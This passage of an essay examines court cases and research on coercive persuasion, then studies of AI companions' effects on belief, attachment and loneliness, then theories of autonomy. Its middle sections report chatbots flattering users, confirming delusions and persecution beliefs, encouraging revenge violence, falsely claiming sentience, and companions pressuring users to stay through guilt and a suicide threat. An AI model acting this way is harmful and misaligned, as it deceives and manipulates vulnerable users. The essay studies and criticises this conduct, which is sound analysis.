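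These numbers rule out an irresistible technique. They also fit a comparison that the judge in the Fishman case borrowed from a brief. Almost everyone hands money to a mugger with a knife, but only some people give to a harmless beggar. The near-uniform response to the knife lets an observer infer coercion without knowing what anyone was thinking. The responses of Barker's visitors varied, more like people's responses to the beggar.

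A technique can wrong people even if it fails on most of them. A swindler who writes to a thousand pensioners and robs forty has a lower success rate than the church, but the other pensioners' refusal doesn't show that the forty chose freely. Some visitors may have been unusually open to pressure, which an average would not show. The lie about who was running the course also wronged everyone who believed it, including those who left after the weekend. Barker studied British workshops, while the Californian branch was known for hiding its identity, so its recruits may have responded differently.

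I would be a mistake, however, to treat this reply as a rescue of Delgado's argument.

If the workshops worked on only a few visitors, an expert cannot infer from attendance that a particular member has lost her will. Someone has to show that she was one of those few, and that ordinary persuasion doesn't explain her decision just as well.

The step about freedom of thought has a different weakness. Most people get their religion from their parents before they can judge it, and many adult converts turn to a faith when they are lonely, bereaved or exhausted. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief someone's own, but if freedom of thought excluded every belief with a cause like these, it would protect few beliefs.

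Delgado's conclusion would not follow even if all his premises were true. Deprogramming people behind a locked door is closer to the prison thought reform Lifton described than a workshop they can leave is. If thought reform destroys free thought, there is little reason to expect a second round to restore it.

### What the American Psychological Association decided

In the 1980s Singer chaired an American Psychological Association task force on "deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control", or DIMPAC. Its draft report covered religious groups, unconventional psychotherapies and commercial self-improvement courses. Members of the responsible board who saw the draft in autumn 1986 mostly thought it was good, as Thomas told the task force in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*. They sent it out for review because the subject was so important.

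The two outside reviewers were harsh. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa had no sympathy for Moon or Scientology, but he wrote that "brainwashing" explained nothing and that psychologists should admit how little they knew about such techniques. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut complained that the task force relied on anecdotes and flawed studies, and that it had no data for its statement that a significant percentage of members were clearly harmed. He also pointed out that the dependency it described could occur between doctors and patients, or parents and children.

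The American Psychological Association's *Final Report of the Task Force* (1987) is a five-paragraph memo, dated 11 May 1987, in which the board declined to accept the task force's report. The board thought the report lacked scientific rigour and an "evenhanded critical approach". It asked the task force's members not to suggest that the association supported their views, and said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

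The board's memo rejected a manuscript but left the underlying question open, though opponents of the theory have often cited the memo as a scientific verdict against brainwashing. The reviewers could not find the evidence that Singer's theory needs, so anyone who relies on the theory still has to provide it.

The association had meanwhile made itself look less neutral. Early in 1987, before it had finished with the task force's report, it signed a brief in the Molko case that called Singer's theory scientifically meaningless. It soon withdrew its name, saying that it should wait for the report and that withdrawing did not mean it agreed with the other side.

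### An expert theory without a consensus

Steven Fishman faced eleven counts of mail fraud for obtaining settlement money from shareholder lawsuits between 1983 and 1988. He pleaded insanity, saying the Church of Scientology had brainwashed him. Singer was ready to testify that the church's methods had made an already suggestible man's whole view of reality delusional. Ofshe would have said the church had directed the scheme and used Fishman as little more than a clerk. Prosecutors replied that Fishman had joined only in 1986, after most of the alleged crimes.

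The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California asked whether scientists in the field generally accepted the theory. The two sides had filed equal numbers of statements from reputable psychologists and sociologists. The judge also relied on the association's rejection of the DIMPAC report, though he misdated the rejection to October 1988 and described it more broadly than the memo justifies. He quoted Lifton himself, who had written in 1987 that cults were "not primarily a psychiatric problem". He found no consensus that persuasion without force can remove free will, or on how to measure such a loss.

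He therefore excluded the thought reform testimony but let Singer describe her examination of Fishman and give an opinion on his sanity. This distinction is useful in other cases too, because a clinician may be able to say that a man is delusional without being able to say that an organisation caused the delusion.

### Judging the recruiters' conduct

Two years earlier, in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the Supreme Court of California had found a way to hold recruiters responsible without judging anyone's faith. David Molko, whose twelfth day at a farm is described above, was a 27-year-old law graduate. At the start he asked his hosts whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, asked outright whether they were "Moonies". Recruiters did not tell her the truth until 22 days after they met her.

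Molko and Leal both stayed on and later became formal members. Deprogrammers hired by their parents then abducted them and talked them out of the church, and the two sued it. The church conceded, for the sake of argument, that its members had lied, but said the lie no longer mattered because Molko and Leal knew the truth before they joined. They answered that by then coercive persuasion had left them unable to refuse.

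The judges ruled that a jury should hear the fraud claims. Experts disagreed about whether brainwashing exists, so the judges treated it as a question of fact and did not decide it themselves. The Katz case was different, they said, because those parents had wanted to confine current believers and change their faith. A fraud suit by former members confined nobody and left the church free to worship, preach and recruit openly. The judges also considered making brainwashing a crime, compelling deprogramming, and requiring informed consent before trying to convert someone, but thought each would burden religion more than a fraud suit.

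The vote was 6 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. In *Leal v. Holy Spirit Ass'n for Unification of World Christianity*, the dissenter, Anderson, thought the supposed manipulation was simply religious persuasion. In the Los Angeles Times' *Groups Debate Impact of ‘Moonie’ Court Ruling on Mainline Religions*, an official of the National Council of Churches objected that no one will ever listen to a despised group that must identify itself at once. That is a real burden, but Molko and Leal had asked direct questions and received false answers.

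The ruling still relied on the disputed theory to explain why the plaintiffs stayed after learning the truth. Their accounts of losing their will are hard to assess because they gave them after being deprogrammed. The lies are much easier to prove. Molko could also try to recover a $6,000 gift on the ground of undue influence, which would repair part of the damage without correcting his beliefs.

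Leal's claim of false imprisonment failed. She accepted that nobody had physically restrained or threatened her, but said she had stayed because she believed her family would be damned if she left. The judges held that warnings of divine punishment are protected religious speech.

### A will "overborne" at home

Robin George was 14 when she first visited a Hare Krishna temple in California, and 15 when she ran away to join the movement in November 1974. Devotees hid her from her parents for most of a year, in New Orleans and then in Ottawa. A jury awarded her and her mother $32.5 million, which the trial judge cut to $9.7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*.

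Singer testified that Robin's will had been overcome by late October 1974, and experts pointed to a vegetarian diet, short sleep and chanting. But that October, Robin was still living with her parents and going to high school. A year later she left the Los Angeles temple and took a bus home by herself. Both facts count against the theory that she could not choose, though they don't show that the movement treated her well.

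A state appeal court decided *George v. International Society for Krishna Consciousness of California* for the second time in 1992. It held that false imprisonment requires force or a threat of force, even if the plaintiff alleges brainwashing. Robin admitted that nobody had restrained her. The judges thought that, without fraud or force, she was suing over religious practices her family disliked. After the first appeal, she had told the newspaper that the court did not understand mind control, and that she might have doubted her own claim if she had not lived through it.

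Her mother's claim was more successful. Devotees had concealed Robin from her parents by buying her tickets under false names, telling her to disguise herself as a pregnant woman and arranging for a letter to arrive from Mexico, where she had never been. The judges upheld $400,000 for the distress this caused her mother, though they ordered a new trial on punitive damages. They treated the concealment as a wrong against the parents, regardless of what had happened in Robin's mind.

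### Mind control without a victim

Russian courts used the theory against an entire community when they dissolved the Jehovah's Witnesses' organisation in Moscow, partly for "mind control". In *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow and Others v. Russia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights noted that the term had no generally accepted scientific definition, and that the Russian courts had neither defined it nor named a single victim. When several thousand Witnesses signed a petition defending the group, the trial court assumed that psychological pressure had made them sign. By that reasoning, no member's testimony could ever count as evidence that the group had not controlled her.

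The judges were equally strict about the evidence of harm. They discounted relatives' accounts of sudden personality changes because people's personalities change in the ordinary course of life and these relatives were estranged and upset. The Russian courts had cited six family conflicts in a community of about 10,000. The judges said that to show the religion broke up families, those courts needed to compare the rate of break-up among Witnesses with the rates among other believers and non-believers.

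Strasbourg Observers (2010) agreed with the outcome but criticised the judges for appealing so often to what is "commonly known". The criticism is fair, because the court demanded statistics from one side and should have relied less on generalisations of its own.

The judges still accepted that pressure can invalidate a choice, and that a hospital may ask whether a patient who refuses blood is expressing her own will. They also recalled an earlier Greek case, in which soldiers had found it hard to withdraw from religious conversations with their superiors, while civilians could end such conversations. A court can verify a military rank, a locked door or a lie. Together these cases suggest that coerced belief is best identified by what someone did to the believer, rather than by what she believes or how fervently she believes it.

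### France's attempt at a definition

French legislators nevertheless tried to define the condition itself. A 2001 law made it a crime to abuse a person in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". The state must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques capable of altering judgement, and the abuse must lead the person to do, or fail to do, something that causes them serious harm.

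In May 2024 parliament added a separate offence of putting or keeping someone in that state, if this seriously damages their health or leads them to do something seriously harmful. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the accused went on to exploit the subjection. The basic penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

"Techniques capable of altering judgement" could describe an advertisement or a moving sermon, so French law relies mainly on the requirement of serious harm to exclude such cases. A court must also decide whether pressure caused the harmful choice, a question the experts in California could not resolve. But the law at least punishes the person who applied the pressure, and does not authorise relatives to confine the person who suffered it.

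### Lifton's features in an AI relationship

Users of an AI companion can close the app, so they are not captive, and a claim like Robin George's would fail at once. Dread of losing the companion does not show that a user is unable to decide, even if Schein's phrase about "psychological forces" might seem to cover it. People also stay in marriages and monasteries because they dread a loss, and that does not show that they are unable to decide either.

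AI companions don't hold users captive, so milieu control is mostly self-imposed. The 15-year-old who role-plays for hours hears from fewer people than she used to, but her parents can still talk to her every evening. The comparison with a closed group becomes stronger if the companion disparages her friends or encourages her to keep secrets. Software can also generate statements like the one a temple president made to Robin George, that her parents were demons.

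Most AI relationships also lack a group like the cellmates who applied much of the pressure in the prisons Lifton studied. Some users find people online who share their beliefs, but those forums rarely control where anyone sleeps or eats. Two of Lifton's criteria, the demand for purity and the dispensing of existence, require someone with the power to shame or exclude, and a chatbot trained to please is badly suited to do either.

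The most important difference from thought reform may be that chatbots have no single doctrine. Chinese officials knew what a prisoner was supposed to believe, and they worked against his resistance. A sycophantic chatbot tends to return the user's own ideas in better prose, so two users may end up with opposite convictions. The man who wants to free a captive chatbot probably built his belief with it over months. The belief is therefore more his own than a prisoner's confession was, but it may also have met less opposition. Lifton's list cannot establish how far chatbots change people's beliefs, which has to be measured.

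Other features fit better. Users confide things they tell nobody else, and the software may save them, but confiding usually brings comfort, whereas a prisoner's confession brought more accusations. An automatic message that arrives at a meaningful moment can feel like mystical manipulation, even if nobody planned the timing. A user and a chatbot can develop a private vocabulary and treat a brother's objections as proof that he has not understood. These habits resemble loaded language and doctrine over person, but close couples and small political sects have them too.

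The courts' focus on conduct is easier to apply to AI relationships than Lifton's list. Under the California rule, fraud requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false and intends another person to rely on it. The widower knows that his partner is software, so he has not been deceived about that. The rescuer may have read many false statements on his screen, but he would have to show that the provider, or some other person, knew they were false and intended him to rely on them. The girl's parents might have a claim of their own if a provider deliberately helped her deceive them, whether or not she wanted the help.

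## How AI relationships change beliefs and attachments

A woman who says that a chatbot has changed her brother may mean that heavy users differ from other people, for instance by being lonelier. She may instead mean that the chatbot caused the difference, or that it did so in a way that wronged him, by deceiving him or playing on his guilt. These three claims need different evidence, because lonely people may seek out chatbots in the first place, and a chatbot could change someone simply by being good company.

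Surveys can show that chatbot users differ from other people, but not whether chatbots caused the difference. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner. Some of them may have drifted away from their partners because of the chatbot, while others may have turned to it because the relationship was already failing. Researchers have to assign people to chatbots at random to distinguish these explanations. They also need to read what a chatbot wrote to judge whether it wronged anyone.

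### Inside the chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One of the 19 had died by suicide. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and, because the logs held 391,562 messages, used an AI model to label them. They also labelled 560 messages themselves, and the model matched the majority of human raters about 78% of the time.

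More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (the paper's introduction gives a figure above 80%), and 37.5% attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. About 21% claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient.

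Some chatbot replies were dangerous. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge with her beside him. Users sent 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper gives two different figures for how often the chatbots encouraged it, 17% of cases in one place and a third in another.

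This is strong evidence about what the chatbots wrote, but much weaker evidence that their replies caused the delusions. The researchers recruited people who already blamed a chatbot, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. They had no diagnoses and no comparison group of similar users who stayed well. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, but infatuation could explain both the message and the length.

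Clinical reports have the same weakness, because nobody can observe how the patients would have fared without the chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite a case study by Pierre and others of one person's delusional experience with a chatbot, and a review of psychiatrists' notes by Olsen and others, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Someone who becomes psychotic during weeks of heavy use may also have stopped sleeping, taken a drug that can cause psychosis, or been falling ill already. Sleeplessness is especially hard to interpret, since it could be a cause of the illness, an early symptom, or a result of chatting all night.

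Agreement is still a plausible cause. Friends will usually express some doubt about an odd idea, but a sycophantic chatbot won't. One user in the logs began by writing fiction with a chatbot and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation by Chandra and others in which sycophancy led even ideal reasoners into delusional spirals. A simulation can show that this is possible under certain assumptions, but not how often it happens to people.

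The logs also resemble one another. All 19 users discussed themes such as awakening, consciousness or superintelligence with the chatbot at least four times, and one tried to found a church. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the resemblance may come from that model's tendencies rather than from a shared doctrine spreading between users. The researchers also selected for delusions, and their sample can't show how many people share such beliefs or whether they would recognise each other as fellow believers.

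### How often it happens

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for distorted beliefs among ordinary users of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The model rated 0.076% of them (about one in 1,300) as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. It flagged signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% (about one in 2,100).

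Typically the user proposed the false idea and asked Claude to confirm it, Claude did, and the user built on the answer. In some conversations, Claude responded to claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Some users then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret.

These rates are per conversation, so they don't measure the share of people who develop a delusion. The model rated each conversation separately, without information about whether a belief was months old or whether a user who complained of a stalker really had one. Sharma and colleagues think their count of actual distortions is probably too low, because people who come to regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot to say so. That is reasonable, though rating errors could make the count too high or too low.

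In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot is keeping them in touch with reality. Training chatbots on such approval could encourage more conversations of this kind.

Current chatbots still show behaviours associated with delusional spirals. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests how they respond to 677 conversation histories from the logs of 18 users who reported such spirals. The test compares chatbots fairly because each one responds to the same histories. But the users cannot react to the new replies, so the test cannot show whether a more sceptical chatbot would have changed anyone's mind.

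### A belief that chatbots can cause

The evidence for a cause is stronger for one kind of belief. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a large randomised trial at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They trained a "steering vector", a set of numbers that makes a model behave more like a friend when added to its internal activity and less like one when subtracted. They used it to create five versions of the same chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

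The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of these versions. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about politics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

After a month, people who used a warm version of the AI scored about 5 points higher than people who used a cold one on a 100-point scale of belief that AI is really conscious. They scored 11 points higher on whether AI seems conscious. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious, and a single conversation did not measurably change that belief.

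A 5-point shift is much weaker than the conviction of the man who is spending his savings to free a chatbot he believes is captive. But because participants were randomly assigned, the shift is hard to explain by the kind of people who like chatbots. The way it was produced is also open to criticism. A language model's claim to have had a childhood is false, and the steering vector was meant to produce such claims, among other behaviours. We can't tell from the trial how much of the shift came from these claims and how much came from humour and friendliness, which aren't deceptive.

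### Warmth and attachment

The same trial offers the best evidence on attachment. On 100-point scales, people who used a warm version scored about 6 points higher than people who used a cold one on sadness when conversations ended, about 10 points higher on feeling understood, and about 6 points higher on interest in having an AI companion in future.

Participants came to enjoy the chatbot less. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at parting rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues call this a signal of dependency, borrowing the distinction between wanting and liking from addiction research. However, it is a pattern in questionnaire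 answers, and people can show it without being addicted.

The researchers also measured behaviour, so as not to rely only on what people said about themselves. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Moderately warm versions drew the most goodbyes, but people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, so warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. The behavioural evidence is less clear than the questionnaire results.

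Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

Giving a chatbot memory had no effect on most of what Kirk and colleagues measured, although users often say that memory draws them in. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* felt that her companion really cared because he would bring up small details she had told him long before. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, only some participants had a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the others, and found it slightly more like a friend. Even without memory, warm versions struck people as more personalised than cold ones, so friendliness may create an impression of being known.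 But the trial lasted only a month, and the widower's two years of shared history may matter to him in a way that it could not detect.

The trial mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, which limits what we can conclude from it about harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging whether a companion has harmed someone by comparing their situation with two alternatives, one in which they had no companion and one in which they had a more responsibly designed one. Evidence that a cooler chatbot causes less attachment bears on the second comparison. It may be a reason to change the product, but it doesn't show that the widower would be better off without his AI partner.

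### Loneliness, comfort and null results

Some users feel better after talking to a chatbot. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, in which people who had reported more loneliness felt less lonely after using a companion chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial shows that talking to software can help people who are unwell, but a companion app without that clinical purpose may not have the same effect.

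Such comfort may not last. In the British trial, warm chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more than cold ones, but the advantage shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or to loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough to make a large average effect in either direction unlikely, at least at this level of use. This is evidence against both the hope that a friendly chatbot will cure loneliness and the fear that a few weeks of talking to one will harm most people.

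People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, so the difference may be due more to a benefit from discussing politics than to harm from discussing personal matters. This interpretation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single conversation.

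OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a comparable study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Every participant used a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both trends. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also points out the lack of a comparison group that didn't use one.

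People who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. This is the most relevant finding for worried relatives, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused these changes, because participants chose how long to chat. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week, for example, might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more.

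The randomly assigned topics are better evidence of cause. People assigned to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. In the British trial, personal conversations increased reliance compared with political ones. These findings don't strictly conflict, because the comparison groups differ, but they make it hard to maintain that intimate conversation generally increases dependence.

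*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports that another randomised trial, by Jiang and others (2026), found that for some groups a relationship with an AI companion drew time and energy away from relationships with people. If so, the daughter has some reason to worry about the widower. But he still has lunch with her every Sunday, and the trial doesn't show that he belongs to one of the affected groups.

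The trials provide little evidence about the 15-year-old. The British trial included only adults, and the average participant in OpenAI's was almost 40. OpenAI's heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while the 15-year-old spends several hours. Research on teenagers relies largely on what they write about themselves. Namvarpour and colleagues collected 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts by users who were probably teenagers. These users described comfort and practice for difficult conversations, but also lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and trouble stopping.

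Their selection method overrepresented problems. They searched 895,600 posts for key terms, giving extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress, and then instructed the model that picked out quotations to favour signs of dependence. This is a sensible way to study overreliance, but it can't measure how common it is. The girl's parents can learn from these posts what overreliance may feel like, and that some people who suffered from it also valued what the companion gave them.

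Adults describe similar benefits. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions in which people valued chatbots for being available at any hour, for not judging them, and for letting them confide without feeling that they were burdening a friend. People in the same discussions also worried about dependency and about chatbots that validate delusions. An intervener who removes a companion also removes the benefits, and may have no substitute to offer in the middle of the night.

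### Companions that resist being left

People are not necessarily wronged when a chatbot's warmth makes them attached to it, but the case is different when it keeps them by making them feel guilty. The most vivid evidence of chatbots doing this is in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, for which Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries about their romances with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats.

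One woman's AI companion asked her every morning whether she really loved him, however often she reassured him. Another woman was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent a notification asking why she was with a person instead. A third had chosen a character who became possessive and told her what to wear. When she tried to leave, he wrote that he would kill himself. She knew that he was not real, but the threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

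Quarrels could also cost money. One companion would act angry and block his user, who then used her free daily messages trying to win him back. When they ran out, she had to pay for more.

The excerpts come from 16 volunteers who chose what to share, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. The excerpts fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because a chat doesn't show what the company intended. For instance, another user created the character who threatened suicide, basing him on a mentally ill figure in a book. The pleas also failed fairly often, since six of the 16 relationships had ended. One companion encouraged its user to go out and talk to people, while reminding her that she would always have it.

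Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and others, which found that companion apps use emotional manipulation when people try to end a conversation. Knox and colleagues hypothesize that guilt might also keep someone in a relationship with a companion, which they leave for others to test. They quote a Replika user who worried that the companion would be left alone, or erased, if the user could no longer talk to her. A person with that worry may stay to protect the companion long after they stop enjoying the conversations.

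A provider's intent matters less once it knows what its product is doing. A suicide threat from an AI companion pressures the user to stay by making them feel responsible for a death. A company that learns of such messages and doesn't stop them is profiting from a fear it could remove, which is wrong even if the user would have stayed anyway.

### From averages to one person

A study's average effect does not show whether a chatbot changed a particular person, which is what relatives need to know. Kirk and colleagues estimated that when people discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot, one extra person in every 11 came to want it more while liking it less. Together with their reported odds ratio of 1.70, this implies that roughly 27% of those people showed the pattern, compared with 18% otherwise. If these conversations never prevented the pattern in anyone, they caused about a third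 of the cases among the people who had them. The other two thirds would have shown the pattern anyway, and the questionnaire answers don't show which group a person belongs to.

Nobody can do even this calculation for delusions, because the chat logs have no comparison group. Transcripts show that chatbots often agree with users and sometimes appeal to guilt, but they can't show how much either behavior contributes to a delusion or to a user's decision to stay. Randomized experiments support the claim that a chatbot's warmth increases attachment. The evidence that its memory does so is weaker than users' own accounts suggest.

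The rescuer's brother might find hundreds of messages in which the chatbot endorsed the mission to free it. He would have good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, and some reason to think the messages made matters worse. But he still would not know whether the rescuer would have fallen ill without them, or would recover if they stopped.

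## Autonomy: when a person's present wishes may be overridden

The rescuer's brother could concede that he cannot prove what the chatbot caused and try another argument. A conviction that grew out of months of flattery, he might say, is not really the rescuer's own, so nobody wrongs him by removing it. Delgado argued along these lines about religious converts. The general argument has four steps:

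1. People owe respect to beliefs and attachments that are a person's own.
2. Beliefs and attachments are not the person's own if they come from a process that bypasses reason.
3. Some AI relationships produce beliefs and attachments in this way.
4. Overriding those beliefs and attachments therefore does not violate the person's autonomy.

Autonomy here means running one's life by one's own judgement. The philosopher Serene Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, calls it a "paternalism-limiting concept". A doctor, for instance, defers to a patient's decision about treatment because it is the patient's own in the doctor's view. Declaring that a belief is not the believer's own therefore removes the usual reason for leaving that person alone.

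Randomised evidence supports only a weak form of premise 3, since a month with a warm chatbot shifted some beliefs slightly. A chatbot also influences users mostly through sentences, which they can read and dispute. Flattering or false sentences give users bad material to reason with, but they don't bypass reason as a drug would.

### Mill's bridge and Feinberg's pause

John Stuart Mill gave the classic example of justified interference in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". If the bridge is only risky, however, the man alone can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others may warn him, but must then let him go. Mill made exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone in a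 state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

Mill's exception depends on whether a person can still reflect, so being absorbed isn't enough to meet it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day is absorbed, but so is a novelist finishing a book. The exception doesn't cover the widower, though it might cover the rescuer if he can no longer consider that he could be wrong.

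The rescuer's brother could also appeal to Mill's bridge example. The rescuer wants to free a conscious being, and if the chatbot is not one, his spending will never achieve that. This is a good argument, but it would also let an atheist stop a pilgrim from spending her savings on a journey to please God. The man at the bridge would thank whoever stopped him as soon as he heard about the rotten planks, whereas the pilgrim and the rescuer have heard the objections to their beliefs and rejected them. Mill's example best supports intervention when the facts are plain and the person would accept them if there were time to explain.

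Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, developed Mill's exceptions into a theory now called soft paternalism, which allows interference with a choice for the chooser's good only when the choice is not sufficiently voluntary. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes an earlier version of the rule, under which the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary" or when temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. A foolish choice can still be voluntary. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains that a bad outcome does not justify interference unless the decision itself is defective.

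Feinberg's allowance for a temporary check is useful to the rescuer's brother. A bank could hold a large payment for a day or two while someone asks the rescuer what he is buying and why. But the pause is only for finding out whether his choice is voluntary. The parents in the Katz case wanted thirty days to change their children's minds, which Feinberg's rule does not support.

Mill and Feinberg also justified a narrower kind of intervention than the four-step argument does, namely stopping a harmful act. The man pulled back from the bridge keeps all his beliefs except the one about the planks, which he gives up because he learns that they are unsafe.

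### Does it matter where a desire came from?

Harry Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, disagrees with Premise 2, which makes a belief's origin decisive. People can step back from their desires and accept or reject them, and in his view a desire that someone accepts is their own, however it arose. He writes that "what counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves". He imagines a father who feels a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. The father rejects it with horror, so although the impulse is in his mind, it gives him no reason to act.

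Frankfurt had earlier used drug addicts to make the point. In a 1971 article quoted in Pomona College course notes, he wrote that an unwilling addict can say "a force other than his own" moves him to take the drug. A willing addict is glad to have the craving and would try to get it back if it faded, according to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*.

Some AI users resemble the unwilling addict. Suppose a man deletes his companion app every Sunday, reinstalls it by Tuesday and hates himself for it. If he asks a friend to keep his phone overnight, the friend is helping him do what he wants without overriding his wishes. The widower is content with his attachment and has made no such request.

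But a companion might produce both a desire and the person's approval of it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who grew up believing that wives should obey. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she had no such disobedient feelings. Frankfurt's account favours the wish to be obedient, though her upbringing may have put it there. Similarly, the rescuer says that he has never thought more clearly, but a chatbot may have been telling him so for months. His approval of his belief is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the belief is his own.

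Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, therefore added the condition that people must identify with what motivates them and must come to do so in an acceptable way. In a later book he contrasted influences that improve a person's ability to reflect with those that subvert it, such as hypnotic suggestion, subliminal influence and coercive persuasion, but he admitted that he had no general account of the difference. The experts in the Fishman case could not agree on the theory of coercive persuasion, so an intervener can't simply assume that it belongs on the list.

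Colburn's partial answer is that an influence undermines autonomy if it could explain the person's commitment only if it stayed hidden from them. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience come out wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. Once they learn about the advertisements, they must either find a reason of their own or disown the craving.

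This suggests that an intervener can, without force, explain the influence and see how the person responds. A user who thinks the chatbot has independently confirmed his theory may not know that developers trained it on replies people liked. If he drops the theory when he finds out, it depended on his ignorance. If he keeps it and offers other reasons, people can challenge them. The result is less informative when someone is ill, because a delusion can persist despite explanation.

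John Christman put history into the definition of autonomy. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which in plainer words are:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
- This lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

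The strongest cases for taking history into account are extreme. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, imagines a woman who worked hard to become exceptionally kind. One night, without her consent, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer. The next morning she acts on her new values wholeheartedly. Frankfurt would have to hold her responsible, since he thought responsibility did not depend on how a person came to have her values. Mele thinks it does, and most readers will probably agree.

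Mele's principle helps the rescuer's brother less than he might hope, because it applies to a sudden and radical change, made without consent, that leaves none of the person's old values strong enough to oppose the new ones. The rescuer changed over months of conversations he chose to have, and his wish to free a captive may express a hatred of cruelty that he has always had. Even after a belief is implanted, some of what a person does can still be his own doing. In Mele's example, Phil is a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and Mele doubts that most readers would deny him credit for it.

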